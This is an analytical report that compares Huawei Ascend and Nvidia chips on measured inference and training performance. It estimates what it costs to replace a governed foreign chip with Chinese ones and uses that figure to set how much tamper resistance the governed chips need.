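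According to udn, Huawei designed its large 950DT systems mainly for training, and they are still in testing. No one has yet published a utilisation figure for training on this chip. Using the 910-series range for it is a guess. The 950DT's faster links should help, but its design is new, so engineers have had less time to tune the software.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix

Chinese chips have a much better record in inference. In their 2025 paper on the CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues compared the Ascend 910C with published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links. All the systems ran DeepSeek models with the same design.

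The 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second in the normal configuration, 90% of the H100's 6,288. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 for the 910C assumes that work is spread perfectly evenly across the model's experts, which doesn't happen in practice. The H100 reaches 7,417 under the same assumption, so the ratio is still 90%.

In decode, the 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second, 89% of the H100's 2,172. The conditions differed slightly, with the 910C serving 96 users at a time at 49 milliseconds per token and the H100 serving 128 at 56 milliseconds. Both results assume that the system guesses an extra token, a common way to speed up decode, and is right 70% of the time. The 910C used 8-bit integers, which did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on 16 tests.

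The token counts also give a rough estimate of utilisation. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters, and so 74 billion operations, per token. Prefill at 5,655 tokens per second therefore takes about 420 trillion operations per second, or 28% of the 910C's 8-bit peak. In decode, utilisation was just under 10%. The H100's utilisation works out to 23% in prefill and 8% in decode, so the 910C used a slightly larger share of its peak in both stages. In decode, this is mostly because the 910C has a lower peak but nearly the same memory bandwidth.

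These results also come from Huawei, whose engineers tuned the software for this model. They raised prefill throughput by 23–31% by overlapping communication with calculation. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reported an earlier claim of 60% for inference overall. Better software may explain some of the difference between 60% and 90%, and Huawei's choice of conditions may explain some of the rest.

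### DeepInfer and the 950DT

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service. It also released performance data from that service, which are better evidence than a laboratory test by the chip's maker. But DeepSeek has reasons to make Huawei's chips look good, since it has ordered many of them and may get them at a discount.

The data cover about two hours of heavy traffic that afternoon, when DeepSeek was running its V4.1 Flash model on 950DTs and on a rival chip. According to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, DeepSeek did not name the rival, but the industry generally believes it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The average input was 98,000 tokens. The system could reuse stored results from earlier requests for 97.2% of input tokens, which left roughly 2,700 new tokens to process in an average request.

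Half of the 950DT's users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, compared with 205 on the rival chip. After that, each user received about 138 tokens per second from the 950DT and 239 from the rival. These are good speeds for a user, but we can't calculate a throughput ratio from them without knowing how many users each chip served.

TecnoAndroid reports that the 950DT processed 26,030 tokens per second per card in prefill, and the Blackwell chip 77,740. In decode, recent software changes raised the 950DT's rate from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per card, a factor of 2.75. TecnoAndroid puts the new rate at about 30% of a GB200's when both chips deliver tokens to each user at the same speed.

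The 950DT achieved this gain mostly by serving more users at once. Multiplying throughput by the time per token gives about 32 users per card, up from about 12. The time per token fell only from 5.0 to 4.7 milliseconds. DeepSeek had spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32, which left each card with fewer experts to hold and read from memory.

World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* reports that Deutsche Bank got a higher decode ratio, 42%, from the same release. This is probably because its figure comes from live traffic, in which the Blackwell chip gave each user tokens 73% faster than the 950DT did. As on the CloudMatrix, a chip can serve more users if each one accepts a slower answer, so slowing the Blackwell chip's answers to the 950DT's speed would have raised its total throughput and lowered the ratio. For a buyer who needs equal service, 30% is the better figure.

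| Comparison | Stage | Chinese chip, tokens/s | Nvidia chip, tokens/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C and H100 (Zuo and colleagues) | Prefill | 5,655 | 6,288 | 90% |
| 910C and H100 (Zuo and colleagues) | Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 89% |
| 950DT and Blackwell (TecnoAndroid) | Prefill | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| 950DT and GB200 (TecnoAndroid) | Decode, equal speed per user | about 6,800 | about 22,700 (implied) | 30% |
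| 950DT and Blackwell (World Journal) | Decode, live traffic | not given | not given | 42% |

At the same prices per token, a 950DT brought in 37% as much revenue per hour as its rival, which is close to a weighted average of the ratios for the two stages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used to count one Blackwell chip as four Ascends, but the newer data suggest it is worth about three.

A GB200 has about five times the 950DT's rated dense FP4 throughput and twice its memory bandwidth, so a roofline calculation suggests an advantage of up to 5 to 1 in prefill and about 2 to 1 in decode. The measured ratios are 3 to 1 in prefill and 3.3 to 1 in decode at equal speed. In prefill, the 950DT evidently uses a larger share of its rated throughput than the GB200 does. In decode, the GB200's advantage is larger than its bandwidth alone can explain, probably because of its faster links and more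 mature software.

Comparisons with older Nvidia chips are less certain. According to udn, Chinese media compared DeepSeek's data with Nvidia's published tests and concluded that the 950DT was slightly faster than an H200 in inference. Nvidia ran its tests under different conditions, so the comparison is only rough.

### A model that suits the chip

The DeepInfer ratios are for one model, which DeepSeek designed with Huawei's hardware in mind. Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly co-designed for inference on Ascend. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash so that its experts could be spread over 64 cards, which suits Huawei's optically linked systems.

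Other models might do much worse on the 950DT. V4 compresses the stored conversation, which cuts the memory needed for it by a factor of 50 when inputs are very long. A model without this compression would need more memory for each user. The 950DT has only half as much memory as a B300, so it would fill up sooner, serve fewer users at once and produce fewer tokens per second. Huawei's simulations for Pangu show that training speed also depends on the model's design, and that a narrower design could reduce it by up to 25%.

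Prefill is a small part of the work in this unusual traffic because 97.2% of the input has already been processed. A company that analyses a new document in every request could rarely reuse earlier results, so its costs would depend much more on the prefill ratio. TecnoAndroid's report doesn't make clear whether the prefill rates include reused tokens. If they do, the ratio for new text could be different.

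The type of Nvidia system used in DeepSeek's comparison is also uncertain. In Shan and colleagues' tests of V4, chips in a 72-chip GB200 rack achieved up to five times the throughput of B200s in a smaller setup. If the unnamed rival chips in DeepSeek's comparison were in eight-chip servers, the 950DT would compare less well with a full rack. An independent test that ran several models on both chips at equal speed per user would resolve much of the uncertainty. In June, Shan and colleagues announced plans to compare Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 using the same test software.

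### What porting the software costs

A governed Nvidia chip would run a company's existing CUDA programs, but switching to Ascend requires the company to adapt them. Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* describes this adaptation as a large investment in research and development, even where the Chinese hardware is good enough.

Engineers' wages for adapting a model add little to the cost per chip for a large buyer. Shan and colleagues estimate that tuning V4 for inference took thousands of engineering hours across several makes of chip. If adapting a model to Ascend takes 5,000 hours at $100 an hour (invented figures), the total is $500,000. Spread over DeepSeek's 160,000 chips, that is about $3 per chip. It is $500 per chip for a company with 1,000 chips, and $5,000 per chip, or 13% of a 950DT's price, for a company with 100.

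Software delays can cost more than the engineers' wages. A 950DT that costs $37,300 and has a working life of four years loses about $780 of its value every month, whether or not the software is ready. For 1,000 chips, one idle month costs about $780,000, which is more than the $500,000 cost of engineering.

Adapting training would cost more. Suppose a company with 6,000 Ascend 910Cs assigns 100 engineers to the work for six months, at $200,000 a year each. Their wages come to $10 million, or about $1,700 per chip. If the chips are idle during that time, each also loses $2,050 in value. Together, the wages and lost value add 23% to the price of a $16,400 chip. A company that uses the chips for inference while it works on training, as DeepSeek did after its failed run, avoids most of the lost value. These figures exclude the cost of releasing a model late.

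DeepInfer should make inference on Ascend cheaper for others. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* quotes an analyst, Liu Dingding, who says small companies no longer have to start from scratch. But the release supports only V4.1 Flash, so a company with its own model would still have to adapt the code. UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* lists parts that users have to add themselves, including storage for earlier results, staged deployment and load balancing. DeepSeek kept its own storage system private, and without a similar one, another company is unlikely to match the 97.2% reuse behind DeepSeek's results.

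New tools may reduce the cost further. DeepSeek writes its Ascend kernels in TileLang, a programming language that lets developers write a kernel once and run it on any chip whose maker has adapted the compiler. In *ForgeTrain*, AI systems write the training software for both Ascend and the H100. But its Ascend examples are models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters, far smaller than Pangu Ultra MoE, and most of the difficulties DeepSeek and Huawei reported came from coordinating thousands of chips.

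## What does it cost to replace one foreign chip with Chinese ones?

For generating text, the Ascend 950DTs that replace one Nvidia B300 cost about $124,000. Servers, buildings and four years of electricity raise that to about $190,000, roughly three times what the B300 costs on the same basis. An H200 is much cheaper to replace, at about $37,000 to $71,000 in chips. The number of Chinese chips that do the work of one foreign chip matters more than any other input:

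> substitution cost = (foreign chip's useful rate ÷ Chinese chip's useful rate) × cost per Chinese chip

The term in the first brackets is the replacement ratio. It doesn't have to be a whole number, because large buyers replace chips by the thousand. At a ratio of 3.3, a company would need 3,300 Chinese chips to replace 1,000 foreign ones.

### The chips alone

The table uses the September price of $37,300 for a 950DT and the ratings and measurements already given.

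| What the buyer wants to match | Calculation | 950DTs per B300 | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 8.0 ÷ 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 | $75,000 |
| Measured prefill | 77,740 ÷ 26,030 tokens/s | 3.0 | $111,000 |
| Measured decode, equal speed per user | 1 ÷ 0.30 | 3.3 | $124,000 |
| FP4 arithmetic on paper | 13.5 ÷ 2.0 PFLOP/s | 6.75 | $252,000 |

The measured rows are the best guide for a company that serves language models, because they include the effects of software and of the links between chips. The figure in the FP4 row is too high for most inference, because a Blackwell chip rarely keeps all its arithmetic units busy.

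Some 950DTs may also fall short of the 2.0 PFLOP/s in the last row. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sells several variants and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributor's article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, lists the 950DT at 1.56 PFLOP/s in FP4. At that rate, matching a B300 on paper would take 8.7 chips, costing $323,000.

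The measured rows only approximate a B300, because DeepSeek probably used a B200 or GB200 for comparison. In Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a server with eight B300s ran DeepSeek-R1 20% faster than one with eight B200s, and in rack systems the GB300 was 28% faster per chip than the GB200. As a rough conversion, a 20% advantage would raise the replacement ratio to 3.6 for prefill ($134,000) and 4.0 for decode ($149,000).

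That conversion may overstate the B300's performance. On Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, the eight-chip B300 server was no faster than the B200 one. The B300 also has no more memory bandwidth than a GB200, so it should gain less where memory bandwidth limits decode. A decode ratio between 3.3 and 4.0 is reasonable.

### Does the ratio depend on how busy the chips are?

The 钛媒体 contributor argues that no single ratio exists, because the gap widens as each chip serves more users. The evidence comes from DeepSeek's charts for the 950DT and the B200, each running the same model on 64 chips with the same settings. The contributor read the values off the charts by eye, so they are approximate.

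The next table shows the 950DT's output at four loads and compares it with a B200's in two ways. The first comparison gives both chips the same number of users. The second adds users to the B200 until each user gets the same speed as on the 950DT, which requires interpolating between the points on the chart.

| Users per 950DT | Tokens/s per user | 950DT, tokens/s | B200, same number of users | Ratio | B200, same speed per user | Ratio |
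|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 338 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 1.1 | 8,400 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 294 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 1.2 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 213 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 1.5 | 22,100 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 131 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 2.1 | 26,500 | 3.2 |

When both chips serve the same number of users, the ratio rises with that number, from 1.1 to 2.1 in the table and to 2.8 at 256 users per chip. But the B200's users also get faster answers. At 64 users per chip, each receives 280 tokens per second from the B200, compared with 131 from the 950DT. When both chips give users the same speed, the ratio stays between 3.1 and 3.4 regardless of load, which makes the figure of 3.3 more credible than a single measurement would.

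The same charts are consistent with the smaller gap in DeepSeek's live traffic, where the 950DT answered more slowly than the B200. At the two speeds recorded there, the charts imply that a 950DT produces about 40% as much as a B200. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) gives 42% for decode, so replacing one B200 takes 2.4 950DTs and costs $89,000. That lower cost applies to a buyer who accepts slower answers.

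A small company may be able to replace foreign chips almost one for one. DeepSeek's DeepInfer software needs at least 128 chips to run efficiently, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. A company with too little traffic to fill 128 chips of either make would therefore buy 128 whichever make it chose. Under light load, each user would get 94% of the foreign chip's speed, according to 中财网's figures.

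### Adding servers and electricity

Four years of electricity cost $5,300 for each 950DT. If the server, network and building again cost $15,000 per chip, each 950DT costs $57,600 in total. A B300 bought for $40,000 would cost $61,800 on the same basis, if it draws as much power as a GB200.

| What the buyer wants to match | Chips | Server, network, building | Electricity | Total | Multiple of a B300's total |
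|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | $75,000 | $30,000 | $11,000 | $115,000 | 1.9 |
| Measured prefill | $111,000 | $45,000 | $16,000 | $172,000 | 2.8 |
| Measured decode | $124,000 | $50,000 | $18,000 | $192,000 | 3.1 |
| FP4 arithmetic on paper | $252,000 | $101,000 | $36,000 | $389,000 | 6.3 |

The extra costs raise every substitution cost by 54% but don't change the multiples in the last column. A 950DT and a B300 have similar prices and running costs per chip, so almost all of the cost difference between them comes from the replacement ratio.

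The electricity figure could be too low. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek's planned campus in Inner Mongolia will have 1 gigawatt of power for at least 160,000 950DTs, or 6.25 kilowatts per chip. That is more than three times the 1.9 kilowatts assumed here, which includes cooling, and would bring the cost of electricity to $17,500 per chip over four years. But DeepSeek probably plans to use some of that power for other chips it adds later, so $17,500 is an upper limit.

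### Can the cheaper 950PR do the work?

A buyer who mainly needs arithmetic can use the 950PR, which costs about $12,000. Based on rated specifications, the buyer would need 6.75 of them to match a B300's FP4 rate, at a total cost of $81,000. At the Atlas 350 card's lower rating, the buyer would need 8.7, for $104,000.

In practice, prefill might take far fewer chips. If the 950PR matched the 950DT's measured prefill rate, three would do the work for $36,000. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the 950PR, and its slower memory would probably reduce its speed somewhat.

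Servers and buildings then cost more than the chips. If they cost $15,000 per chip and electricity costs the same as for the 950DT, three 950PRs come to $97,000. Matching the B300's full FP4 rating would cost $218,000. Weak chips also waste some power while idle. Shan and Patel's 950PR drew 203 watts with no program running, a third of the Atlas 350's power limit.

A company could use 950PRs for prefill and 950DTs for decode. If half of its Blackwell chips did prefill and half did decode, as in DeepInfer's smallest configuration, the Chinese chips needed to replace each Blackwell would cost $80,000 on average. That is about a third less than using only 950DTs, if the 950PR performs as well as hoped.

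### Replacing an H200

The H200's FP8 rating is about 1.9 times the 950DT's, which implies that replacing one H200 would take $71,000 worth of 950DTs. The H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth, which lowers the cost to $45,000. ComputerBase, a German technology site cited in *Huawei-Aktie*, considers even older Hopper chips more powerful than China's newest, which is true on both of these measures.

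The two chips are much closer in reports of actual inference. Chinese media comparisons relayed by udn put the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200. *用昇腾950DT跑批量AI绘图，实际效率高不高啊？* (选购思维课, 2026) describes an October test by China Mobile and its partners in which eight 950DTs produced more text under heavy load than eight H200s, with less variation in response times. The article nevertheless rates the 950DT at 80–90% of an H200 overall, or 1.1 to 1.25 chips per H200. It is self-published, and the test took place at Huawei's research centre.

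Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习产品性能中心* provides an independent check. It claims that a B200 produces about four times as many tokens as an H200 on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. If a 950DT does 30–42% of a B200's work, it should do 1.2 to 1.7 times as much as an H200. This estimate combines results from different models, so the exact range means little, but it fits parity better than it fits the paper gap.

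One 950DT is therefore a fair replacement for an H200 in inference. The 950DT costs $37,300, or $57,600 with servers and electricity. Work limited by arithmetic speed would still need about two 950DTs to replace each H200.

### Training

Training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and the available utilisation figures are relative to 16-bit peak performance. At the 21% utilisation that Beam's developers achieved, a B300 does 0.47 PFLOP/s of useful work. The next table uses the 15–30% range from Huawei's older chips for the 950DT too.

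| Chip and utilisation | Useful PFLOP/s | Chips per B300 | Chip cost | Total with servers and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at 30% | 0.147 | 3.2 | $120,000 | $185,000 |
| 950DT at 15% | 0.074 | 6.4 | $240,000 | $370,000 |
| 910C at 30% | 0.234 | 2.0 | $33,000 | $73,000 |
| 910C at 15% | 0.117 | 4.0 | $66,000 | $147,000 |

The 15% rows are the fairer comparison with the B300, because they count useful operations the way Beam did. Huawei says its training tests on the 950DT have produced "good results", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, but Huawei has given no utilisation figure.

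For training, the older 910C costs 60% less than the 950DT for the same work at 15% utilisation, including servers and electricity. But Huawei makes it with foreign memory from a shrinking stockpile, and its links to other chips are less than half as fast as the 950DT's. Large training runs need fast links, so the 910C may lose some of its cost advantage as clusters grow.

These costs also assume that the training run succeeds. DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascends in 2025, and buying more of them would not have helped. Until the software improves, a developer in that position effectively cannot replace foreign chips for training at any price.

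### Low, middle and high scenarios

The three scenarios below estimate the cost of replacing one B300 with 950DTs. In the low case, a large customer gets a 20% discount and electricity is half price. In the high case, the chip's price rises by another 20%, which is possible given the demand since November. The server and building costs are invented in all three.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
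| Price of a 950DT | $30,000 | $37,300 | $45,000 |
| Server, network, building per chip | $10,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Electricity per chip, four years | $2,650 | $5,300 | $5,300 |
| Inference: 950DTs per B300 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Inference: chip cost | $71,000 | $124,000 | $192,000 |
| Inference: total | $102,000 | $192,000 | $301,000 |
| Training: utilisation of the 950DT | 30% | 20% | 15% |
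| Training: 950DTs per B300 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Training: chip cost | $96,000 | $180,000 | $289,000 |
| Training: total | $137,000 | $278,000 | $452,000 |

The low inference ratio of 2.4 comes from live traffic. The high ratio of 4.3 is the equal-speed figure and includes the GB300's full 28% advantage over the GB200. The inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high, so the true cost for an ordinary buyer probably lies well inside these ranges.

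### Which input matters most?

Changing one input at a time in the middle inference scenario gives the following totals.

| Input | Range | Total per B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 950DTs per B300 | 2.4 to 4.3 | $137,000–246,000 |
| Price of a 950DT | $30,000 to $45,000 | $168,000–218,000 |
| Electricity per chip, four years | $2,650 to $17,500 | $183,000–233,000 |
| Server, network, building per chip | $10,000 to $20,000 | $175,000–209,000 |

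The replacement ratio affects the total most because it multiplies every other cost. A 10% increase in the ratio adds $19,000 to the total, while a 10% increase in the chip's price adds $12,000. The cost of electricity has a wide range only because of the campus ceiling, and changing it by 10% moves the total by less than $2,000.

The task can change the ratio more than any uncertainty about a single task. With the middle scenario's other assumptions unchanged, replacing a B300 for training at 15% utilisation costs $370,000, almost twice as much as replacing one for inference. A single substitution cost therefore leaves out the most important fact about the buyer, which is what they will use the chips for.

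Prices have moved quickly, though. If a 950DT cost $20,000, as Epoch AI assumed, the middle inference total would fall by $58,000 to $134,000. The cost of adapting software matters mainly to small buyers. It would raise the total by 9% for the company with 100 chips in the earlier example.

The Ascend 960DT could lower the substitution cost next year. If it did twice the 950DT's work for the same price and running costs, replacing a B300 for inference would cost $96,000 instead of $192,000. Foreign chips will improve too. Tom's Hardware rates Nvidia's VR200, due this quarter, at 50 PFLOP/s for FP4 inference, equal to 12.5 Ascend 960DTs.

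### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI found that a B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT, which implies that the chips to replace one B300 cost $135,000. This is close to the $124,000 based on measured decode, partly because two errors nearly cancel. Epoch AI's price for the 950DT is too low for today's market, but the ratio of the chips' rated FP4 speeds overstates how many 950DTs inference needs. Epoch AI also found that the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, which implies a cost of $40,000. The low price is the only error in that estimate, which rises to $75,000 at the September price.

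DeepSeek's revenue figures imply that replacing one foreign chip costs $101,000. According to HK01, a 950DT earned 118 yuan per hour and the rival foreign chip earned 318.1, or 2.7 times as much. This ratio is below 3.3 mainly because DeepSeek charges the same price per token regardless of speed. Zaobao cautions that DeepSeek did not disclose what it pays for chips, energy or upkeep, so readers cannot tell from revenue alone which platform is more profitable.

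TecnoAndroid goes further, claiming that DeepSeek recovers its spending on Ascend hardware about as quickly as on Nvidia clusters. Reported prices allow a rough test. Earning 118 yuan per hour around the clock, a 950DT would recover its 250,000 yuan price in 88 days. A Blackwell chip bought for $40,000 would need only 35 days. It would take as long as the 950DT if it cost about $101,000. On China's unofficial market last spring, a B300 server cost more than that, at $125,000 per chip. The claim is therefore plausible for a company that buys smuggled chips, but not for one that could buy a governed chip at an official price.

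Comparisons of raw power show a larger gap because they ignore price. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best at the time, the 910C. But five 910Cs cost $82,000 at September prices, only about twice the $40,000 price of one B300.

McGuire also cites the older claim that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, and uses it as evidence about training although it was about inference. If that figure is right, replacing one H100 would take 1.7 of Huawei's 910Cs, at a total cost of $27,000.

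快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) relays an internet user's calculation that the 950DT produces more tokens per watt than a B300. The calculation relies on specifications for a model that nobody had yet run on the 950DT. DeepSeek's measurements suggest that Blackwell chips generally produce more tokens per watt than the 950DT. A 950DT has 30% of a GB200's decode output and 78% of its power draw, so it produces about 39% as many tokens per watt.

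Server rents offer a check that doesn't depend on quoted chip prices. A server with Huawei's older Ascend 910B2 chips rents for 12,000 to 17,000 yuan a month, according to *Monthly rental for an 8-card Kunlunxin R200 server in South China*, a report from the price-tracking firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). SMM's *Monthly rental of Atlas 300V full system in South China* gives 7,000 to 10,000 yuan for a server with Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. If both servers hold eight chips, the Chinese one costs about 1.4 times as much to rent per unit of peak 16-bit performance.

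That multiple is far below the B300's 3.1, but it matches the H200's, because one 950DT costs 1.4 times the H200's official price. Chinese chips are a moderately expensive substitute for foreign chips that are at least a generation old, and a very expensive one for a B300. The cost of replacing a governed chip therefore depends heavily on which generation the United States allows companies to sell.

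## How does the substitution cost limit the tamper resistance a governed chip needs?

A buyer who compares only prices will tamper with a governed chip if tampering costs less than the price gap between that chip and the Chinese chips that would replace it. For a governed B300 that generates text, the gap is about $84,000. For a governed H200, it is about $10,000, and a modest change in either chip's price can eliminate it. Both figures fall if tampering destroys some of the chips.

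### The break-even formula

Suppose a company buys N governed chips at a price of p each. It spends F once to develop a way to tamper and then t on each chip. The method works on a share s of the chips and leaves the rest worthless. The company ends up with s × N usable chips, and each of them has cost:

> (p + t + F/N) ÷ s

The alternative is to pay the substitution cost, S, for Chinese chips. Tampering is the cheaper route if the amount above is less than S. Multiplying both sides by s and then subtracting p gives:

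> t + F/N < s × S − p

The left side is the cost of tampering per chip, and the right side is the break-even tampering cost. A governed chip is secure enough against this buyer when tampering with it costs more than the break-even amount.

The formula assumes that both routes provide the same useful compute over the same period. It also assumes that servers, buildings and electricity cost the same either way, which understates the cost of the Chinese route. Other differences fit into the existing terms. S includes the cost of adapting software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and t includes the loss of any warranty or software updates that results from tampering.

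### A B300 and an H200

If every attempt succeeds, s is 1 and the break-even cost is S − p. The table uses $40,000 for a governed B300 and the September price of $37,300 for an Ascend 950DT.

| What the buyer wants to match | 950DTs to replace one B300 | Break-even, chips only | Break-even with servers and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | $75,000 | $35,000 | $53,000 |
| Measured prefill | $111,000 | $71,000 | $110,000 |
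| Measured decode | $124,000 | $84,000 | $130,000 |
| FP4 arithmetic on paper | $252,000 | $212,000 | $327,000 |

The last column is higher because a buyer has to house and power several 950DTs for every B300. Half-price electricity for domestic chips would cut the decode figure in that column by about $9,000. The examples below include only chip costs, so a designer who wants a safety margin should aim for more tamper resistance than they indicate.

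The break-even cost is more uncertain than the substitution cost because it is the difference between two large numbers. In the earlier low and high scenarios for inference, the chips needed to replace a B300 cost $71,000 to $192,000, a less than threefold range. Subtracting $40,000 leaves a break-even cost of $31,000 to $152,000, an almost fivefold range. For training, the middle scenario gives $140,000.

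The owner of an H200 has much less reason to tamper with it. One 950DT roughly replaces an H200 for inference, so at the official H200 price of $27,000 the break-even cost of tampering is about $10,000. The 25% duty on licensed H200s would cut that to less than $4,000. If 950DTs were also discounted by 20%, the break-even cost would be negative, meaning Huawei's chip would be the better buy even if tampering were free. For work that depends on arithmetic speed, however, matching the H200's FP8 rating takes $71,000 of Huawei's chips, so the break-even cost is $44,000.

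When s is 1, the gap between S and p is also what a law-abiding customer saves by choosing the governed chip over Huawei's, so a seller can't offer law-abiding customers a large saving without offering tamperers the same one. Raising the price of a B300 by $10,000, for example through a duty, cuts the break-even cost by $10,000 but also makes the chip less attractive to law-abiding customers.

### When tampering ruins some chips

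*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), a design study for accelerators with a built-in security processor, proposes a sealed enclosure with sensors that would disable the chip before an intruder could switch off the limits. Disabling the chip this way reduces s in the formula.

The next table shows the break-even cost if half the chips survive. Its last column gives the success rate, p ÷ S, at which the break-even cost reaches zero. Below that rate, the buyer loses money even if the tampering itself is free.

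| Chip and task | Break-even with s = 0.5 | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| B300, memory bandwidth | below zero | 54% |
| B300, measured prefill | $16,000 | 36% |
| B300, measured decode | $22,000 | 32% |
| B300, FP4 on paper | $86,000 | 16% |
| H200, inference | below zero | 72% |
| H200, FP8 on paper | $8,500 | 38% |

For decode on a B300, halving the success rate of tampering lowers the break-even cost by $62,000. With servers and electricity included, the break-even cost falls from $130,000 to about $45,000, because the buyer doesn't install the ruined chips. Reliable self-disablement could therefore provide much of the tamper resistance that would otherwise have to come from barriers that are expensive to break.

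*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different way to make a successful attack unlikely, which is to scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks the operating licence and controls a small but essential part of the circuitry. An attacker would have to defeat all the blocks without damaging the parts they control.

If the blocks are independent, an attacker with a 99.99% chance of defeating each of 10,000 blocks succeeds on 0.9999^10,000 of the chips, or 37%. The break-even cost for decode is then only about $6,000. At 99.98% per block, 14% of the chips survive and tampering can't pay. This calculation doesn't apply if all the blocks share a flaw that would defeat them together, so Petrie recommends putting several different block designs on each chip.

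An attacker also learns from failure. If the first 500 attempts ruin 500 B300s and the method then works almost every time, the attacker loses $20 million of chips once, and s is close to 1 for the remaining chips. Self-disablement keeps the break-even cost down only if it still works against experienced attackers.

False alarms limit how sensitive the sensors can be. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If false alarms destroyed 1% of B300s over their working lives (an invented rate), the direct loss would average only $400 per chip. Interruptions to large training runs could cost considerably more.

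### One-off costs shrink with scale

A one-off attack cost of $1 billion is prohibitive for a company with 1,000 chips, at $1 million per chip, but spread over 100,000 chips it comes to $10,000 each. If tampering added no further cost per chip, a buyer who wanted B300s for decode would save money by tampering with about 12,000 of them. At a success rate of 50%, the buyer would need about 45,000.

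Some Chinese companies buy on that scale. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would do about as much decode work as 48,000 B300s. Replacing them with tampered B300s would save about $4 billion before any tampering costs. A company in that position could spend $1 billion developing a tampering method and still have more than $60,000 left to spend on tampering with each B300.

N can also be larger than any one company's order, because companies can share or sell a method. American officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May. Spread over that many chips, $1 billion would be about $1,100 per chip. If each chip generation requires a new method, N counts only the chips in one generation, which could still be hundreds of thousands.

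### Why repeatable attacks matter most

Suppose defeating design A costs $1 billion the first time and $100 for every chip after that. Defeating design B takes no special research but requires $100,000 of work on every chip.

| Number of chips | Design A, cost per chip | Design B, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,100 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,100 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,100 | $100,000 |
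| 880,000 | about $1,200 | $100,000 |

Opening a single chip costs 10,000 times as much with design A as with design B, but only design B deters a large buyer. Its cost per chip stays above the $84,000 break-even at every scale, while design A's falls below it at about 12,000 chips. Governments worry most about large clusters, so the cost of opening the ten-thousandth chip matters much more to them than the cost of opening one in a laboratory.

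A compromise at the factory is an extreme case of a repeatable attack. One change can affect every chip in a production run, so the attacker's cost per chip could be close to zero. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements, also warns that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass all of a chip's other protections.

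Designers can limit how many chips an attacker can unlock with one method. In Petrie's scheme, different batches of chips would rely on different licence-signing keys, so a stolen key would unlock only one batch. If each batch had 10,000 chips, an attacker would have to recover the cost of each theft from at most 10,000 chips. Giving every chip its own secrets limits attacks further, because work on one chip then reveals less about the next.

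An enclosure must cost more to defeat if it protects more chips. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* notes that an enclosure around several chips would probably be quicker to design, but an attacker would need to defeat only one enclosure to reach them all. To deter a buyer who wants B300s for decode, an enclosure must cost $84,000 to defeat if it holds one chip, about $675,000 if it holds eight, and about $6 million if it holds a rack of 72.

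Ansari argues that working on thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. The break-even cost of $84,000 per B300 would pay for about five months of an engineer's time at $200,000 a year. Ansari would be right about buyers who compare costs if the work on each chip took longer than that or needed equally expensive equipment, but wrong if a technician could do it in a week. Ansari gives no cost per chip, so the argument depends on the assumption that the work is slow.

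### Detection and penalties

Tampering becomes less profitable if the chipmaker can discover a method and block it. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, analysed a similar problem in software, where a thief uses one unreported flaw to rob many organisations in turn. Each theft carries some risk of exposing the flaw, after which the software's maker repairs it. In their model:

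> value of the flaw = (expected gain per theft − expected punishment) ÷ chance that a theft exposes the flaw

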